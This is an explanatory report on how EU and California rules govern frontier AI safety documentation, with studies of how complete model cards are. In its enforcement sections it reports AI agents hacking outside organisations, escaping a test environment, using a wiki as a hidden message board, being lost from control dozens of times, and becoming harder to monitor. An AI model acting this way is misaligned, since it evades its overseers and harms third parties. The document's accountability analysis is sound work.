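The Code's safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards, and to give them to the AI Office on request. Signatories must keep these records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

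### What a Model Report has to argue

Signatories also have to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, or Model Report, for each model with systemic risk, though one report can cover several closely related models. In it, the developer must mainly justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. It must also state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification, and explain how it decided to go ahead with the model and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

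The supporting evidence, as set out in the safety and security chapter, includes:

- an analysis of each systemic risk, which must always cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- all evaluation results that matter for these risks, with the tasks, the scoring, comparisons with human performance where they apply, and the elicitation (the effort made to bring out the most the model can do);
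- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations, and the measures against theft of the model;
- the access and resources that in-house and outside testers had, with any available reports from the outside testers;
- the versions on the market, the system prompt and the topics on which the model should refuse;
- how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months.

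The random samples are especially useful to a checker because the developer can't select flattering ones, and they may reveal bad scoring or a technical fault that lowered the model's score. But if a fault spoiled 10% of the runs, five random samples would include a spoiled run only about 41% of the time, compared with about 96% for 30 samples. The developer has to provide more samples if the AI Office asks for them.

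A developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, but it must still provide an interim report without delay that justifies accepting the risks. Anthropic's public card for Fable 5 could leave part of its argument about risk to a later report, but the Code does not let a signatory postpone the corresponding argument to the AI Office in the same way.

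A developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples are new abilities from further training or tools, a serious incident or near miss involving the same or a similar model, and better testing methods. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why, and the AI Office must receive it within five business days of the company approving it.

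### What reaches the public

The rule on publication is much weaker. Signatories must publish a summary of their safety framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken the safeguards. The published summary of a Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the developer decides first.

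A "similarly safe or safer" model needs no summary. To qualify, a model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, than a reference model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer makes this assessment too, but must justify it to the AI Office.

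These rules set a minimum. A developer can publish its whole Model Report, and the Code mentions a public link as one way to deliver the report to the AI Office. Anthropic's system cards go well beyond a summary, but a developer could publish something closer to Google's short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and still argue that it had met the Code's publication rule.

A gap in a card is therefore hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers manipulation much more briefly than Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies have signed the Code, so both have to analyse manipulation for the AI Office. Readers who have only the card cannot tell whether Anthropic put a fuller analysis in a Model Report, though they can ask the company.

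The Code also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's in-house tests. Independent evaluators do not depend on the developer, financially or otherwise, and are free to reach their own conclusions. The Code exempts models that count as similarly safe or safer. It also exempts developers that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but these developers must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

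The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for testing most risks and methods. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 business days from first access to final report. The shorter period alone does not put OpenAI in breach, because the figure is only an example and testers who have already prepared their tasks may need less time. The 20-day figure is still a useful comparison for any card that gives the dates of outside tests.

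After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days, barring exceptional cases. These requirements are the part of the Code most likely to produce new public evidence. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and anyone can check whether they have.

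Sending evidence to a regulator has an advantage over publishing it, because the AI Office can demand the underlying records and test the model itself, while a reader who doubts a result in a card can only ask for more evidence. A developer also risks a fine if it misleads the AI Office in reply to a formal request. For tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, which nobody could safely publish in full, review by the AI Office is probably the best check available.

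Nobody outside the AI Office can check its work. The office must follow Article 78's confidentiality rules for the information it receives, so outsiders may never learn that it found a fault or missed one. National regulators can't step in either, because the AI Office has sole authority to enforce these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). For most tests, developers could publish much of a Model Report without harm, including the sample sizes and scoring method. Keeping those details private does little for safety and deprives the public of a way to check the claims.

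### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now request documents (Article 91), evaluate models and demand access to them (Article 92), and order a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine developers for refusing access to a model or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

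In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers where these are not enough.

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The organisation Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Between the start of September and mid-November, Anthropic,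 OpenAI and Google together published at least four long cards or safety reports for new frontier models. A team of 36 would struggle to read the private documents corresponding to these reports closely, let alone repeat the tests.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

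Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that too.

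Virkkunen would not name the recipients. She said they included some developers of the most advanced models, but that the Commission had left out others with which it was already in close contact. Cornelißen notes that in mid-September the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

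In October Virkkunen disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations during the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

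OpenAI had already disclosed this about GPT-6 Astra in its September card. The Code's examples of what belongs in a Model Report include a model's written reasoning becoming less legible. The Commission may have asked because the reports it had contained too little detail on this point, or only because it wanted an update.

Outsiders have the same difficulty with incident reports, which the Act requires "without undue delay". OpenAI filed one after its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement.

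It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that causes harm before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a model goes on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model it never released. The Code's commitments cover a model's whole life, including development, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

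In November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

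Someone who suspects a developer has broken the rules can report it, but the channel depends on who they are. The European Commission has a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers, and another channel for companies that build on a model. Everyone else can use a tool for complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These systems include products that a developer builds on its own model, so a complaint may have to be about a product, such as a chatbot, rather than the underlying model.

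## What California's SB 53 requires, and checking a card against the developer's own rules

California relies more on publication than the EU, where most of the required documentation goes to a regulator. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. Outsiders can therefore compare the card with the framework to look for promises that the developer did not keep. But each developer writes its own framework, and a developer that promises little can easily comply.

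### Which developers and models the law covers

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

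Outsiders can rarely check whether a model meets the computing threshold, because developers seldom publish the figure and report it only to regulators on the EU's documentation form. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, taking into account whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered. For now, the best evidence that the law applies to a model is usually the developer's own statement.

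A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If the law had applied in July 2025 and Grok 4 was above the threshold, xAI's six-week delay in publishing a card would have violated it. Deploying means making the model available to third parties for use, so a release to a few selected customers counts. Lending the model to an outside tester or using it inside the company does not count. OpenAI therefore didn't have to publish a transparency report on the experimental models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

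Large developers must cover internal use in their frameworks. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 also requires a report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The law leaves it to large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has been modified enough to need one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, explains when it will update a Model Report for the EU but contains no separate test for California. Someone who finds an updated model without a new report therefore has no stated rule for checking whether California's law required one.

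### What a transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish:

- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the types of output it produces;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework;
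- the results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- anything else it did to follow the framework for this model.

A smaller developer can therefore comply without reporting any test results. Even for a large developer, the law sets no minimum length for a summary and does not require sample sizes or scoring methods. Anthropic's 54 pages on dangerous abilities go far beyond what the law requires.

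A system card or model card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report, so developers do not have to write a separate one. A checker who finds no document called a transparency report would need to read the card before concluding that the developer has broken the law.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack or other serious crime that a person plans and directs with a model's help may therefore not count. Most of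 what cards contain on bias, mental health and child safety also falls outside the definition, so a developer could drop those parts of its card without breaching SB 53.

### False statements, redactions and penalties

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban should also cover claims in blog posts and in parts of the card that the law does not require, because it is not limited to transparency reports.

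SB 53 makes an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer writes that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and outsiders later show that it can, that doesn't prove a violation. The developer may have run a sensible test that missed the ability. To rule out the exception, someone has to find out what the developer knew and how it reached its conclusion, which usually means obtaining internal records or hearing from staff. Employees responsible for managing safety risks may be best placed to supply that evidence, and SB 53 protects them if they report a violation to the attorney general.

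Developers can redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A marked redaction at least gives a checker something to ask about. But because the law requires only summaries, a developer can often leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything or having to explain the omission.

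Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under SB 53, but the law sets no penalty for failing to meet them. A big company could face a much larger fine in the EU, up to $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover.

### Comparing the framework with the card

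A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside evaluators, and its review before release. The law largely leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the developer, but once the developer publishes its framework, failing to comply with it is itself a violation.

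A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. A checker should therefore look at the framework again a month after a model's release, in case the developer had not yet published a change when the model came out.

The comparison works best on promises that specify an action and a date. The table shows this comparison for four passages in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

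| What OpenAI wrote | What would show a breach |
|---|---|
| It will publish material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days | A changed framework with no explanation after 30 days |
| It will assess the framework at least every 12 months | OpenAI's internal records, unless it publishes the date of each assessment |
| It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels | Hard to say, because OpenAI gives no measurable definition of "acceptable" |
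| It "may" ask outside experts for input | Nothing |

Other developers' frameworks have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most developers also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified. The study dates from December 2025, so it does not cover frameworks written after SB 53 took effect.

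SB 53 may even encourage developers to write vague frameworks. A developer can be fined for going past a test score it promised to stop at, but if it promised only to keep risks acceptable, it can nearly always argue that it did. Publishing the frameworks gives developers a reason to be specific, since customers and journalists can see which ones are vague. It's unclear which effect is stronger.

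### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own rules required. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At this level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

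OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

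So the card contained both the evidence that OpenAI had followed the rule and OpenAI's reading of the rule. A checker should treat a reading that first appears in a card as another claim by the developer, and check it against the framework's wording. Midas argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release, which seems right, because a developer that can settle an ambiguity in the card can always settle it in favour of the model it is releasing.

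Even on OpenAI's reading, an outsider could not have confirmed compliance. OpenAI said the model lacked long-range autonomy but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Midas pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped a benchmark for autonomous tasks.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it named as its framework for SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For most of them OpenAI describes three tiers of model ability. At the third tier for loss of control, for example, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and people who monitor it cannot reliably tell whether it is evading their control.

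In September, the Midas Project made a new complaint alleging at least three violations in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had published cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none gave a tier for any of the four risks. Midas objected in particular to the missing assessment of loss of control, because OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that summer.

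The wording of OpenAI's framework is weaker than Forlini's description of it as a commitment to assign each new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". For harmful manipulation, it has no table of tiers, calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to rely on monitoring after release. It also never expressly promises to publish a tier. It commits to recording its results in the Model Report for the EU and to publishing "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere.

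| Risk | Tiers in the framework | What the cards offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three, which OpenAI uses for decisions | Ratings under the Preparedness Framework: "High" for GPT-5.6, "Critical" for GPT-6 Astra |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three, mainly about biology and chemistry | A Preparedness rating for biology and chemistry: "High" for GPT-5.6 |
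| Harmful manipulation | None | No tier to report |
| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls exploratory except for self-improvement | A Preparedness rating for self-improvement (GPT-5.6 is below "High"), and tests of alignment and monitoring for GPT-6 Astra |

The cybersecurity gap is the easiest to fill. Forlini describes "Critical" as the level at which a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself, and Tier 3 describes much the same ability, so a reader can reasonably guess that GPT-6 Astra belongs in Tier 3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) leaves more doubt, because a reader has to work out which tier "High" corresponds to for each risk.

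Loss of control is much harder for a reader to check. About 50 pages of the GPT-6 Astra card deal with alignment and loss of control, so Forlini overstates the gap in reporting that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four risks. One sign that a model has reached Tier 2 is that it can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning. The card includes relevant tests of monitoring, but OpenAI doesn't place the model in a tier, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI thinks it has reached Tier 2.

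OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had given a similar explanation before the complaint, when it announced the newer framework. It also wrote in that framework that the two documents together describe its practices.

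This is only a partial answer, because OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as the one SB 53 requires it to follow. OpenAI also wrote there that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting the remaining risk, and that it tests models before deployment to see whether they may have reached a new tier. If it did this for GPT-6 Astra, it should have reached some conclusion about tiers, and SB 53 requires it to summarize the results of such assessments. If it did not, it has to explain why reviewing the tiers was not "appropriate and practicable" for its most capable model.

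The complaint therefore establishes an omission and raises a serious question about loss of control, but not three violations. A court might accept the Preparedness ratings as an adequate summary for cybersecurity and biology, and the manipulation claim looks weak because OpenAI never defined tiers for it. If a court treated each card as one violation, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million.

A checker can also ask OpenAI which tier it assigned to each model, when, and in which document. SB 53 requires the developer to provide a way for people to contact it, but does not require it to reply.

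The same comparison is useful for a developer's voluntary framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a voluntary policy may not itself be a violation. But if a developer falsely claims in a card that it followed the policy, the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk could still apply.

### What the attorney general has done

When Nolan asked about the February complaint, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said it could not confirm or deny any investigation. After the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena in late September as part of a formal investigation of the incident. Bonta's department was also monitoring whether AI companies in general complied with California law.

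California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. One reason may be that the Unfair Competition Law covers business conduct in general, not only catastrophic risk.

The suit relies on OpenAI's public statements about safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. In the opening paragraphs, he refers to the company's assurances in general and does not single out a system card.

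Bonta's method is like comparing a framework with a card, except that he compares what OpenAI told the public with what happened. His evidence came from an attack that the victim noticed and from the state's investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says that even with subpoenas he received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, so an outsider who writes to a developer with a question about its card should expect less.

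OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, but four of them brought a case under the Unfair Competition Law in the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Its opening pages quote the companies' warnings about the dangers of AI, including one from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, to argue that the companies knew of the risks. A candid card could be used the same way in a lawsuit, a risk that Gebru and colleagues foresaw for datasheets.

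### Changes to the law, and similar laws elsewhere

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

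In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and a dozen co-authors (2026) write that SB 53 is based on trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims. They say one of California's main choices in applying the law is how detailed safety frameworks should be. They also want the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

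SB 53 is still weak on verification. It gives no state body a power like the EU AI Office's to test models. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery, but the public will see only an annual report of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027. California therefore depends on the attorney general to investigate most claims in a card, or on outsiders to notice that something is missing.

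According to Ziosi, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* identifies these as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and reports that OpenAI proposed in June to build a federal system from them and SB 53. The three measures may differ in their thresholds and deadlines. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names only California's law and the EU Code, so it doesn't show how the company would meet any different requirements in New York or Illinois.

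SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Barmann reports that a comprehensive federal AI bill, supported by both OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in mid-November.

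## Measuring what a card leaves out

The Midas Project's September complaint against OpenAI began with three cards that gave no risk tiers. Researchers look for such omissions on a much larger scale in completeness studies. They list the items a card should contain, compare many cards with the list, and calculate how much of it each developer has filled in. They need only the published documents, not access to the model or help from the developer. But a false statement counts as much as a true one, so completeness is only a first check.

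Most models that anyone can download come with little or no information about risks. Frontier developers publish much more about their safety tests, but they too disclose little about training data, computing power and the effects of their products.

### How researchers score a card

Researchers first need a list of items to look for, and there is no agreed standard. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compiles 43 ethical requirements, mostly from published guidelines on AI ethics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) starts from an academic index and the EU AI Act's Annex IV, which covers high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models. Its table has 36 items, from the release date to tests for deception.

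They then decide what counts as an answer. Puhlfürß and colleagues marked each requirement as present or absent. Mamirov and colleagues used three labels: "detailed" for specific and substantive information, "mentioned" for something vague, and "absent". If a developer writes only that it tested the model against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), that counts as "mentioned". A detailed answer might give the test, the number of attempts and how many succeeded.

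Researchers also need a rule about where to look. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face and found that 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model. They did not count Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would have raised the result to about 40%. Leaving the policy out is reasonable, since someone who reads only the card would never learn of it, but a reader who saw only the 21.2% could easily conclude that Alibaba has no such policy.

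People, language models or a keyword search can do the scoring. A keyword search is easy but crude, because it matches both "we tested for cyber risks" and "we did not test for cyber risks". Mamirov and colleagues had three language models read the search results for each item and took the majority label. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also used AI agents to find information, but checked every piece by hand because the agents could not yet replace a human search.

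Scorers sometimes mark the same card differently, so a careful study has at least two of them score a sample independently and reports how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. If two scorers each marked 90% of the items "absent" at random, they would agree on 82% of the items, because both would choose "absent" 81% of the time and "present" 1% of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the scorers agreed on 91% of the items, kappa would be (91 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

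Mamirov and colleagues don't report how often their three language models agree with each other or with a person. They also don't explain what happens when the models choose three different labels. Small differences between the scores therefore mean little.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

A total score also depends on the weight given to each item. Researchers multiply each item's mark by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. The table applies this to three invented cards, with 1 for a full answer, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for a missing answer.

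| Item | Card A | Card B | Card C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, version and date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Licence | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Intended use | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Architecture | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General benchmarks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safety: dangerous abilities | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety: jailbreaks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safety: deception | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safety: known failures | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
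| **Score with equal weights** | **70%** | **65%** | **60%** |
| **Score with safety items counted double** | **57%** | **71%** | **61%** |

Card A ranks first when all items have equal weight and last when safety items count double. B takes first place once a safety item counts more than 1.2 times as much as a non-safety item. If safety items still counted double but partial answers earned no credit, C would fall from 61% to 29% and A would move up to second place.

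Mamirov and colleagues give 45 of their 100 points to two groups of items, critical risks and safety evaluation. But within the safety group, red-teaming results (from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) are worth only 1 point, while the token count, a basic specification, is worth 2. No set of weights is correct, since a hospital and a biosecurity agency need different things from a card. For someone with a particular concern, the scores for the relevant items are more useful than the total.

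### Public models on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first very large study. Of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
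|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model and left out how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in the cards' evaluation sections by topic and found results in only 26.9% of the sections, or about 4% of all the cards. The true figures may be somewhat higher if their method missed results that appeared only in tables.

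The team also ran an experiment to test whether fuller cards attract more users. A team member at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models that they left alone.

In the second batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the first batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But they added cards to the two batches only a week apart, so Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after each. With one positive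 result, one null result and only 42 models, the experiment is weak evidence that documentation increases downloads.

Later studies covered more models or more popular ones. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined 456,545 ready-to-use models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024. Developers had documented an evaluation for 15.9% of them and risks for 2.2%. These percentages include models without a card, so they are not directly comparable with those of Liang and colleagues.

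Chakraborti and colleagues then looked at 7,902 open-source models with enough information for a closer analysis. Developers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to also document risks. But among 789 models on a public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation. The researchers suspect that developers competing on accuracy put less effort into looking for failures.

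Chae and colleagues studied 500 of the most popular open-weight models and found that, by January 2026, 498 had a card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. Using a list of safety keywords, they found terms related to information security in the documentation of 288 models, and terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in that of 256.

This much higher figure is not directly comparable with the 2.2%, because Chae and colleagues chose the 500 most-downloaded models, while Chakraborti and colleagues included hundreds of thousands that hardly anyone uses. A keyword is also weaker evidence than a description of a risk. Within the top 500, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety keywords a card contained. The developer mattered much more. Meta's and Google's cards used many of these terms, while Qwen's used few.

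Smaller but more detailed studies found similar gaps. All ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues checked described the quality of the model's data or test results, but none explained how the developer protected the model against outside attacks. Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 Hugging Face cards and found the architecture, computing requirements and performance measures in over 90% of them, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

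### Frontier developers

For *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 cards for recent frontier models, along with supporting documents. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, roughly 160 times the 191-word average that Liang and colleagues found on Hugging Face. But frontier developers often test different things, or run the same benchmark with different tools and settings, so two long cards may have few results that a reader can compare. The group's website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, now condenses the documents for 28 models into short profiles and is a convenient place to start looking for gaps.

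The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from the sources of training data to the model's effect on the economy. The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were all in the middle group, which averaged 36.

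Companies disclosed least about their models' training data, training computation, use and effects. Most reported tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

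Frontier developers' cards leave out much less about safety testing than the cards of most public models, but this is not true of training data. Releasing a model's weights does not supply the missing information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. The EU's documentation form covers several of the items missing in public, but developers send it to the AI Office.

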